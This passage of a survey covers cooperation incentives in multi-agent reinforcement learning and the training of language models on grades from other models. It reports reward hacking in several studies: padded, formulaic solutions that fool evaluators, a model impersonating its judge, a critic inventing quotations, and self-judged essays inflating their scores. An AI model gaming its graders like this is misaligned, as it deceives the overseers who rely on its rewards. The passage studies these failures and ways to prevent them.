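Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients reach mutual cooperation in this game. Each update to the incentive function raises the payment for cooperating and lowers the payment for defecting by the same amount. The gap between the two payments eventually passes 1, and from then on each agent's probability of cooperating rises. Neither the proof nor the experiment on this game, where α was zero, includes the cost of making the payments.

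The experiment matched the proof. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2 per round. When one LIO agent played against an ordinary learner, it got the learner to cooperate by paying it, but defected itself because the learner could not pay it to cooperate. Their joint reward from the environment was near −3.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

In the Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three players when two of them have to pull the lever. LIO also worked with five players. Ordinary policy-gradient agents ended with negative totals because they either stayed put or all went for the door. Agents with a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. Results also varied widely for LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent anticipates its partner's next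 update and uses its own actions to influence that update.

Yang and colleagues used a one-sided Escape Room, where only agent 1 can use the door, to test their explanation for the poor results of the give-reward action. They gave agent 1 ordinary payment actions but kept its payment rule fixed over many of agent 2's episodes, updating the rule only afterwards, on its average result. Once its reward covered this longer period, agent 1 learned to pay, though much more slowly than LIO. This supports the idea that the delay is the main obstacle. LIO did worse when it used the same episode to update the recipient and to judge the payment.

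The other main test was Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from the previous section, here with two agents. An agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In five runs on each of two map sizes, one LIO agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected many more apples than ordinary learners, which cleaned the river but then competed for the apples. They also collected more than agents with a built-in dislike of unequal rewards, and nearly as many as a pair trained centrally on joint reward.

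### What the payer is charged and what it has to know

LIO charges the cost of payments to the incentive function, not the policy. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy shouldn't lose reward for payments it doesn't choose. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the charge was small. In Cleanup, the cost was weighted by α = 0.0001, so a payment of 2 counted as a loss of 0.0002, when an apple was worth 1. In the Escape Room, the cost had full weight, but the step size for learning from it was a tenth of the one for learning from the benefits. A high cost drives payments to zero before either agent has learned how payments affect behavior, while a cost of zero can lead to pointless payments.

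The reward that LIO agents give away is therefore mostly not deducted from their own. When agent 1 gives agent 2 a reward of 2 in the Escape Room, agent 1's policy still trains on 10 and agent 2's trains on 1, a total of 11, although the game itself gives only 9. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that this changes the original game. LIO's results show that agents can learn which behaviour to reward, but they are weaker evidence that agents would do so if they lost all the reward they gave away.

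The recipient can also do badly. In the one-sided Escape Room, agent 2's average reward stayed below zero even with payments included, so it would have done better by staying put. Early payments had taught it to pull the lever, and it kept pulling even when the payments no longer made up for the reward it lost by doing so. This doesn't fit the idea of a compromise, since agent 2 went along only because it explored less as training went on and had nearly stopped trying the alternative.

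In its ideal form, LIO also needs the partner's weights and the details of its update. Yang and colleagues built a decentralised version in which each agent fits a model of its partner to the partner's observed actions and uses it to simulate the partner's update. This version solved the Escape Room with two and three players, but more slowly. Each agent still needs to know what its partner observes, what rewards the partner receives, and that the partner learns by reinforcement. LIO's gradient would take a lot of computation for large language models, since it runs through an update to the partner's whole network.

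### When a partner takes the gift and defects

LIO's payments depend on what the recipient does, so in principle a defector gets nothing, provided the payer can still tell good behaviour from bad. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues tested the payer at intervals against scripted agents. Up to about episode 35,000, it paid more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000 it paid for misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it no longer saw examples of failure. A partner that learned this could have collected payments without cleaning anything. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others, and recipients in their method cannot refuse a payment.

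Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the recipient a reply. In their method, called MATE, an agent whose situation has not got worse sends its neighbours a token of fixed size x as thanks. It judges its situation by whether its reward, plus the change in its estimate of future reward, is at least zero. Each neighbour adds x to its own reward and applies the same test. If it passes, the neighbour replies with +x, and otherwise with −x. The sender's reward for that step becomes

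own reward + largest token received + lowest reply received

A single dissatisfied neighbour can therefore impose a penalty, however many others are content.

The size of the token matters a great deal. In the Coin game, an agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin has another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. With two agents, and leaving out changes in expected future reward, the effect of taking the other agent's coin is:

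| Token size | Owner's reward with the token | Owner's reply | Taker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | 3 |

A small token leaves theft profitable, and a token of 1 cancels the thief's gain. A token of 2 gets the owner to accept the theft and also rewards the thief. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern with four agents, where only a token of 1 produced high cooperation. With larger tokens, a single agent often managed to "bribe" the others to move away so that it could collect the coins alone.

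With the token set to 1, MATE did at least as well as the alternatives in most tests. Two agents with MATE or LIO cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, while gifting agents and ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. In the Coin game MATE came first and LIO second, although with two agents, one LIO agent seemed to reward the other for staying out of its way. In Harvest with 12 agents, only MATE sustained cooperation to the end of training, while cooperation declined with LIO and gifting.

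Phan and colleagues also tested what happens when one agent breaks the rules, for instance by not taking part in the exchange or ignoring penalties. In Harvest, where agents communicate only with those they can see, this made no difference. In the four-player Coin game, where all agents communicate with one another, it reduced cooperation, though the group still did better than ordinary learners.

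MATE's tokens add new reward, so they can also distort what agents do. In Harvest, when tokens were worth 4, agents could earn more by exchanging them while doing nothing than by picking apples, which is a case of degenerate agreement. Phan and colleagues limit the extra reward by counting only the largest token and the lowest reply, but do not remove it.

Kong and colleagues' method, LASE, deducts gifts in full from the giver and adjusts their size to how friendly the recipient has been. The giver estimates how much better off it is because of what its partner did, compared with what it expected the partner to do. With two agents, the share of its reward that it gives away is

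w = (value of what happened − average value over the partner's predicted actions) / (highest value − lowest value over the partner's actions)

and a negative result counts as zero. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 1.2 and a lone cooperator gets −0.2. Suppose the giver cooperates and expects its partner to cooperate with probability p. If the partner does cooperate, the formula gives w = 1 − p, so a giver that expected cooperation half the time hands over half its reward. If the partner defects, w is negative and the gift is zero.

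The gift therefore shrinks as the partner becomes more reliable, which limits how much cooperation it can support. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability p and estimate everything exactly. When the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 1 after gifts, while defecting earns 1.2p. Defecting is again more rewarding once p exceeds 5/6, and the same threshold applies when the partner defects. In the paper's experiment, agents played the game for 100 rounds and had to learn their estimates, and cooperation settled at about 0.93. Ordinary learners ended in mutual defection.

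In Cleanup with four agents, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples, and the other three sent it gifts that narrowed the gap in rewards. Equality was 0.80 on a scale where 1 means equal rewards, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward, though those agents earned a higher total. When a LASE agent played with three scripted agents, it gave more to the one that always cleaned than to the one that always picked apples. When it played with three ordinary learners, its gifts led one of them to start cleaning.

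LASE protects the giver by stopping its gifts, whereas MATE imposes a penalty. But LASE measures friendliness by how much the partner's action helped the giver, so an agent that helped the giver at a third agent's expense would also earn a gift. Kong and colleagues don't examine what happens when agents can refuse gifts.

### Reputation as a learned reward

Payment needs a direct exchange between two agents. Reputation spreads the effect more widely, since each agent's standing depends on how several neighbours judge it. In Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 400 agents on a grid each play social dilemmas with four neighbours and then rate them between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives, and its reward becomes

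game reward × (β + (1 − β)P)

where β is the part of the reward that reputation cannot touch. A poor reputation reduces an agent's winnings. It also reduces its losses, so a cooperator surrounded by defectors suffers more if its reputation is good.

Ratings could drift upwards, so Ren and colleagues use LIO's two-step training to give raters a reason to be selective. Agents rate their neighbours, the neighbours update their policies, and each rater then learns from the reward it earns in the next episode. A rater also loses some reward when its rating of an agent differs from the ratings others give that agent.

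In experiments with this method, 98% of choices in a harsh version of the prisoner's dilemma were cooperative, compared with none when agents could see reputations but the reputations did not affect their rewards. In a milder version, seeing reputations was enough for 95% cooperation. Without reputations, agents did not cooperate in either version. Defectors ended training with reputations below 0.1. Encouraging raters to agree helped only in moderation. Cooperation was highest when disagreement had a weight of 0.2 relative to the rater's own reward. In the harshest setting of that test, cooperation was lowest when the two had equal weight.

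### Language models and the price of helping

The learners in these experiments are small networks playing simple games. Some of that work adds contracts to payments, and Kong and colleagues describe a method called MOCA that allows gifts only to agents whose behaviour meets agreed terms. Whether language models would respond to such payments depends on how they weigh private costs against shared benefits, which Malenfant (2026) tests directly in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In economics, moral hazard refers to cases where an agent bears the cost of an effort that mainly benefits others, who cannot see it.

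In Malenfant's game, each agent chooses among options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by giving up a local reward of 0.35 and paying a query cost k. It can then post a warning. The experimenter sets the query cost and each agent's share of the team's reward, and the agents have no payments of their own to offer. In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script and team success is worth 1 in total. Helping is always good for the team at the costs tested, but it benefits the helper only if

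helper's share of the team reward > 0.35 + k

With a query cost of 0.10, the helper needs a share of more than 0.45. Each model made 3,015 decisions across different costs and shares. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from not helping to helping close to the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013. The error was 0.024 for the open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. However, Opus helped in 46% of the cases where helping reduced its own payoff, and Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of such cases. Both models had calculated the payoffs correctly, and they sometimes said they were putting the other agent's safety first.

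The rule implies how much a model that follows its private reward would need to be paid to help. A helper with a share of 0.25 and a query cost of 0.10 falls 0.20 short of breaking even. Its partner, with a share of 0.75, could pay more than 0.20 and still gain. LIO agents learn to make this kind of payment, but Malenfant's experiments do not test it.

They do show a risk in rewarding only the outcome. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the models' prompts and raise their scores in the full game. With the new prompts, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate at which it queried on its partner's behalf fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on a pattern in the game, in which the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. A partner that paid for team success would have been paying for this shortcut. When Malenfant changed the pattern but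 kept the prompts, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed the pattern, it fell to zero.

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, replays each episode with and without the query and rewards the query only if it improves the result for every possible hidden option. Like LASE, it compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. With prompts optimised using CREDIT, Muse Spark and Opus almost always queried, warned and acted on warnings, even after the pattern changed. The smaller open-weight models learned to query, but still often failed to use the warnings.

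## Models trained on grades from other models

Grades are easier to obtain than payments, because any model that can read an answer can score it. Researchers have used grades from other models to train language models without supplying the right answers, and the trained models improve up to a point. Problems start when the trained models learn to give answers that earn good grades for bad reasons. Adding graders then helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

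### A panel of three models

Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel of Peers*, modelled their method on a class of students who work through exercises without an answer key. Their panel had three models that answer questions about images. All three used the same image encoder and training data, but each had a different language model inside it (Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B or Llama3-8B). A round of training went as follows:

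1. Each model received an image and a question and wrote 15 answers, so every question had 45.
2. Each model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. The sum of the five scores, divided by 25, was that model's grade.
3. The average of the three models' grades was the panel's grade.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades formed a preference pair, provided that the better one had a grade of at least 0.85.
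5. All three models trained on the pairs with SimPO, a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

For example, if the three graders give an answer total scores of 23, 22 and 21, its grades are 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, and their average of 0.88 is high enough. Each of the three rounds drew on about a million images and produced about 300,000 training samples.

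The exchange of favours that raised grades in the worked example can't develop here, because models are trained only on their answers and get no reward for grading generously. Each round starts with the models that the previous round produced, so the graders stay fixed within a round but change between rounds.

Hernandez and colleagues report these average scores on 15 benchmarks:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
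|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 47.7 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Vicuna | 48.0 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 58.2 |

The benchmarks have known answers, so the higher scores show that the models got better at the tasks, not just at earning high grades from one another. Most of the gain came in the first round. The averages for the third round are about a point lower than those calculated from the individual benchmark scores, so the gains may have levelled off less sharply than they appear to in the table.

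Some of the gain may reflect familiar material, because the prompts came from a mixture that included training questions from four of the benchmarks. Vicuna gained an average of 16.5 points on those four and 7.2 on the other eleven. Some early gains did not last. On RealWorldQA, a test of visual understanding, Vicuna rose from 54.8 to 59.8 in the first round, then fell to 53.0 by the third. Mistral lost part of its first-round gain there. Scores did not decline generally across the benchmarks, but the training lasted only three rounds.

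The panel's choices were still better training data than the dataset's own answers. When Hernandez and colleagues trained Vicuna on the answers supplied with 900,000 of the questions, it averaged 54.0, about three points lower than when they trained it on the panel's choices. They describe the supplied answers as short and noisy.

Differences between the models seem to have mattered, because a panel that graded 15 answers from a single model did worse than one that graded answers from all three. When Hernandez and colleagues added a fourth model with little or no training in reading text from images, it improved at that task by learning from the others. Leaving out each model's grades for its own answers made little difference, probably because the answers were anonymous.

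### Ten models and their reputations

In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different kinds of data. For each instruction, two of the models write competing answers and the other eight score both out of ten, with some graders given more influence than others. The two answers form a preference pair. After every 1,000 instructions, all ten models train on all the pairs, and the process runs for eight rounds.

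The score of an answer is an average weighted by each judge's reputation, R:

score = Σ (R_k × score from judge k) / Σ R_k

All models start with the same reputation, and each contest then changes it. For model i against model j, the change is

κ × (score_i − score_j) × tanh(σ_i) × max(|Φ(z_i) − Φ(z_j)|, ε)

Here κ is a scaling factor and σ_i measures how much the model's reputation has moved recently, so a stable reputation changes slowly. The last factor depends on the gap between the two reputations, and ε keeps it above zero. Jiang and colleagues intend this factor to reward victories over stronger opponents. But the formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so a strong model that beats a weak one gains as much as the weak one would have gained by winning, other things being equal. This may help explain why the ten models settled into distinct ranks.

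The best model after training beat the best starting model and four self-training methods on 10 of 12 datasets. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.3% on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K and from 59.9% to 66.2% on medical questions. Jiang and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose which of the ten models to report, so the results still depended partly on known answers.

Updating the models' reputations helped: without the updates, accuracy on GSM8K was 76.5%, lower than that of the best starting model. But a model's reputation, meaning its influence as a judge, was only weakly related to how well it did the tasks, with an average correlation of 0.21.

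The models also grew more alike. A measure of how much their answers differed in meaning fell from 0.178 to 0.142 during training, and measures based on wording fell by less. However, an AI judge rated the final answers as slightly more diverse. Some convergence is expected when every model trains on the same pairs. It may matter for grading because a pool of ten different models did 18.5% better on average than ten copies of the best one, and the pool would gradually lose that advantage as its models converged.

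### Asking a model whether its own answer is correct

A grade can also be a probability. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show an evaluator a problem, a proposed solution and the solution's final answer, and then ask, "Is the answer correct?" The reward depends on the probability that the evaluator gives to replying "Yes". They call the method RLME. Its general formula allows several evaluators and several questions:

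r(x, y) = Σ_j v_j Σ_k w_k log p_jk

Here x is the problem, y is the solution and p_jk is the probability that evaluator j gives the desired reply to question k. The experimenter fixes the weights v_j and w_k in advance. With one evaluator and one question, the reward is just the logarithm of the probability of "Yes":

| Probability of "Yes" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
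| Reward | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −4.61 |

The logarithm penalizes firm rejection heavily. Raising a grade from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the reward, whereas raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.30. Training uses GRPO with six solutions per problem but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so large differences in reward have a larger effect than small ones.

In the main experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base both wrote and judged the solutions. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90% without access to the answers. A copy trained on the true answers improved at almost the same rate. Because accuracy rose so quickly, training probably mostly drew out ability the base model already had, such as finishing its working and putting the answer in the required format.

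Using a frozen copy of the original model as the evaluator made little difference, so a live evaluator did not become noticeably worse at judging as it trained. Changing the evaluator affected accuracy less than changing the model that wrote the solutions. Rentschler and Roberts take this as evidence that checking an answer is easier than finding one. But with two of the other evaluators, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

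The wording of the question also affects what the model learns. In one test, Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the prompt during training, then replaced it with a random one afterwards. Models trained on known answers, or on "Is the answer correct?", often argued for the random answer. For example, one model correctly added up a program's downloads to 366, then changed a monthly figure from 126 to 300 to reach 540, the answer given in the prompt. Another model, trained on whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, reached over 80% accuracy on the same test.

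A question about reasoning can therefore train something that a comparison of final answers would miss. Rentschler and Roberts found a similar effect in reading comprehension. When they added questions about whether an answer relied only on the supplied text, accuracy on a separate test of faithfulness to the text rose from 61.8% to 70.4%, but accuracy on the datasets the model trained on fell from 62.1% to 57.0%.

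### What longer training does

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training the self-evaluating model on GSM8K, its accuracy collapsed while its reward continued to rise. Its solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problems, repeating the final answer many times or using stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts think these phrases exploit acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes.

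One solution from this stage shows how far the reasoning had decayed. A customer has ordered two burgers at $3.20, two portions of fries at $1.90 and two milkshakes at $2.40, and needs to spend $18 to get free delivery. The order comes to $15, so the correct answer is $3 more. The model answered 12 before doing any working, gave the total as $18, and then wrote "18 − 18 + 12 = 12". The solution still looked like a calculation, with numbered steps and a final answer in the right place.

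The obvious remedy is to use more evaluators, on the assumption that a trick that fools one will not fool another. Rentschler and Roberts combined the live model with frozen copies of three others, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, and averaged their log-probabilities. Averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so this is the product rule from the worked example, and a firm "No" from one evaluator sharply lowers the reward. If three evaluators give 0.90 and the fourth gives 0.01, the averaged reward is the same as if all four had given 0.29. A plain average of the probabilities would be 0.68.

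Even so, accuracy collapsed as before. The reward rose more smoothly, but the model found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved even though the solutions were wrong.

RLME's training optimized much harder for the evaluators' scores than Hernandez and colleagues' did, which may explain why their panel improved steadily while RLME's model collapsed. The panel trained for three rounds, each on a fixed set of answers that it had already written and graded. RLME's model wrote new solutions at every step and received the evaluators' scores immediately, so it could keep adjusting to whatever raised them. Its accuracy also rose before it fell, so the panel might have collapsed too if it had trained for much longer.

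Stopping training early avoids the collapse, but the developer needs problems with known answers to decide when to stop, because the reward alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

### Errors that graders share

Averaging works well against some errors and not at all against others. Suppose each grade is the sum of three parts:

grade = true quality + shared error + the grader's own error

Graders can share an error, such as overrating confident phrasing. Their individual errors differ and tend to cancel out. In the following invented example, four graders mark two answers out of ten. A sound answer deserves 7 and a padded one deserves 4, but every grader gives the padded answer 4 extra points for its confident phrasing.

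| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer (deserves 7) | 9 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Padded answer (deserves 4) | 7 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The average score for the sound answer is correct because the graders' individual errors (+2, −1, −2 and +1) add up to zero. The average for the padded answer is 4 points too high, which is the full shared error. Grader 1 alone would have scored the sound answer higher, by luck. The panel's average is higher for the padded answer, and adding more graders of the same kind would make that result more certain.

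The general rule, for n graders whose own errors are independent, is

variance of the average's error = variance of shared error + (variance of own errors / n)

If the shared error has a variance of 1 and each grader's own error has a variance of 4, a single grader has a variance of 5. Averaging four graders reduces it to 2 and averaging eight reduces it to 1.5, but it never falls below 1. Eight of these graders are as accurate as about 3.3 graders (5 / 1.5) with the same total variance and no shared error, and adding more could never make them as accurate as more than 5.

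The problem is worse in training than this calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes a fixed set of answers, while training shifts the model towards answers with high grades. If only one grader overrates an answer, its average grade rises little, but if all the graders overrate it, the average rises by the full amount. Training against an average therefore steers the model towards the weaknesses that the graders share, even if those weaknesses rarely mattered in the model's initial answers.

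In practice, graders' errors partly cancel when their rankings are pooled. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked one another's answers without knowing which model had written which. The researchers pooled the rankings with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the ranking that disagrees least with the individual ones. On one set of general questions, the pooled rankings had an average correlation of 0.37 with rankings from people's votes on a public website, compared with 0.31 for the best single model and 0.02 for the worst. Pooling also reduced the effect of each model's preference for its own answers, probably because each model favours a different set of answers and the biases partly offset one another. Agreement with people was closest on maths and more variable on subjective tasks such as creative writing.

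*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign of shared errors in a study that involved no training. GPT-3.5 played both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge gave scores and advice, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The judge's scores climbed well above those of human readers, who rated the final versions lower than the ones just before them. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier discussion, gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and judge saw the same history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was large. When they saw different amounts of it, the gap was statistically insignificant. Pan and colleagues suggest that both roles exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. The effect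 was smaller with GPT-4.

Using models from different companies reduces the problem but does not remove it. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports on a study that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues submitted on 3 December 2026. Eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Shared errors would produce this pattern, though the calculation above uses a different measure.

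After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. This kind of discussion passes one reviewer's error on to the others, so an error that averaging could have cancelled becomes shared. The discussion also makes the reviewers' agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

Wei and colleagues also had nine AI systems each decide whether to accept papers. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they used AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they used human reviews. Part of that gap is to be expected, because the conferences had based their own decisions on human reviews. The study measures agreement with people, who can also be wrong, and its count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the AI reviewers noticed.

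A weakness that reviewers share is also easy to exploit. *Position*, which argues against automated peer review until researchers have evaluated it rigorously, reports that AI reviewers agree with one another too much, both on the same paper and across papers. Asking a language model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. An author could do this in a few minutes, and a model in training could learn the same trick without anyone intending it.

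### A few true answers

Adding graders doesn't correct the errors they share, so the correction has to come from elsewhere. Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the true answers to a small share of the training problems, but didn't show them to the model that wrote the solutions. Accuracy remained stable through the extended training when the share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

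A made-up example shows how so few answers could be enough. Suppose that, on an ordinary problem, the evaluator gives a "Yes" probability of 0.90 to a correct solution and 0.99 to a wrong solution padded with stock phrases. Padding then gains 0.095 in reward. On a problem where the evaluator has the true answer, it gives 0.99 to the correct solution and 0.001 to the padded one, so padding loses 6.9 in reward.

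| Share of problems with the answer shown to the evaluator | Average effect of padding on reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.095 |
| 1% | +0.025 |
| 10% | −0.604 |

With these numbers, padding stops increasing the reward once the evaluator sees the answers to about 1.4% of the problems. Other numbers would give a different threshold, but the reasons it is low apply generally. The model writing the solutions doesn't know which problems come with answers, so it can't use its stock phrases only on the others. The logarithm then turns each firm "No" into a very large penalty.

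Not dividing by the standard deviation matters here too, because the division would make a gap of 6.9 between two solutions count no more than a gap of 0.095, as in the first table of advantages. If every group contained equal numbers of correct and padded solutions, the evaluator would then need the true answers to half of the problems to remove the incentive to pad. A developer who wants to rely on a few true answers should therefore check that the training method doesn't shrink large penalties.

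Rentschler and Roberts tested this on school maths, where correct answers are easy to get. Tasks without a single right answer would need a different anchor, such as a small number of careful human judgements.

When true answers are available for every problem, peer grades can divide up the credit. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver uses it to give the final answer. In one of their methods, SEPO, a checker scores the final answer as +1 or −1. The models then score themselves and each other. Each model's two scores are combined into one, s, and its share of the credit is

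w_i = s_i / (s_1 + s_2)

The bonus b_i is this share minus its average over the group of attempts at the same problem. The model's reward is 1 + 0.2 × b_i if the final answer is right and −1 − 0.2 × b_i if it is wrong. If the average is 0.5, a model with a share of 0.7 would earn 1.04 for a right answer and −1.04 for a wrong one, so a larger share increases both the reward and the penalty.

This rule leaves little room for grade inflation. If both models always give full marks, each has a share of one half and neither earns a bonus. The grades can change the reward by at most 0.2, while the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2. The grades could still matter when every attempt in a group is right, because only the grades would then distinguish the attempts.

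SEPO's benefit over a shared reward was small. Accuracy on 500 competition problems was 59.2% with SEPO and 57.8% with a shared reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 87.0% with either for a larger model. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. Their other method uses no grades. Like Malenfant's CREDIT, it compares two outcomes, and the Thinker's reward is the difference between the pair's result and the Solver's result alone. This method also reached 59.2% with the smaller model, but only 84.4% with the larger one.

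### A critic in place of more graders

Another way to protect a grader is to reward a critic for pointing out what the grader has missed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on an AI judge's scores. One model, from the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both sides. As "Alice" it solves a maths problem, and as "Bob" it criticises the solution. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not updated during training. This setup imitates a future in which a weaker system, or a person, has to supervise a stronger system.

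The judge reads both sides and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the players can't both gain by going easy on each other. Both sets of rewards update the same weights, so this is a form of self-play, in which copies of one model take all the roles.

Kenton and colleagues used true answers to measure what happened but not to train the model. Their measure of reward hacking is a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are no better than chance:

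MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FN the number of right ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.52. If Alice learns to be more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 68 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The share of solutions it accepts rises from 70% to 93%, while the MCC falls to 0.25. A developer who could see only the reward would think Alice had improved.

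This is roughly what happened without a critic. Alice learned to impersonate the judge or Bob, for example by announcing that the judge was convinced, and did so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it came to accept Alice's steps without much checking. Reward rose, MCC declined steadily, and accuracy peaked and then fell.

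With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because nobody could tell when to stop training on a task without known answers.

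Bob's incentives mattered more than the instructions in its prompt. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that asked Bob to confirm correct solutions and another that asked for the strongest case against Alice. By the end of training, Bob behaved the same way under both. It rarely conceded, and either found real gaps in the reasoning or quibbled over ambiguities in the problem's wording. Training also overrode a prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers, and Alice's accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

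The critic had to be limited too. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Kenton and colleagues kept the game balanced by adding penalties for exceeding a word limit, which they varied from 50 to 150 words. They think a critic will hack the judge unless something limits it. However, a short criticism may not be enough to explain a subtle mistake. They also found the right limits in a domain where they could compare the judge's verdicts with the truth, which a developer working on open-ended tasks couldn't do.

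A weaker judge is easier to fool. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob began bluffing by inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply raised the judge's accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single criticism. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

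Asking the judge which of two solutions was better led to faster reward hacking than showing it one. Replacing Bob with a frozen model worked no better than having no critic. Debate trains more slowly because only half of each batch improves Alice's solutions and the learning rate was four times lower to keep the two players stable.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues with a similar design, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They suspect that Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy for the model, which left little for either side to learn. Kenton and colleagues' own results come from maths, where a mistake is either there or not, and they expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder for a judge to detect on questions of values or taste.

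The judge also limits how much a critic can contribute. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train Bob on two tasks. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong. It improved only slowly at convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, either because the judge was hard to persuade or because its votes were too noisy to learn from.

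## Paying two models to agree: the Consensus Game

A language model can contradict itself about a fact. It may answer Chicago when asked where Barack Obama was born, but approve only Honolulu when it judges candidate cities one at a time. Neither method of asking is reliably better. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats the two methods as players in a game and rewards them for agreeing. Unlike the graders in the previous section, the players don't judge each other, and both earn the same reward.

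### The game and its payoffs

The players are a generator and a discriminator, which are the same language model with two different prompts. For each question there is a fixed list of candidate answers. One round goes as follows:

1. A coin flip picks a label, "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees it.
2. The generator picks an answer from the list to fit the label.
3. The discriminator sees the answer, but not the label, and guesses the label.
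4. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Let π_G(y | v) be the probability that the generator picks answer y for label v, and π_D(v | y) the probability that the discriminator guesses v when it sees y. Each player's expected payoff is

½ Σ_v Σ_y π_G(y | v) × π_D(v | y)

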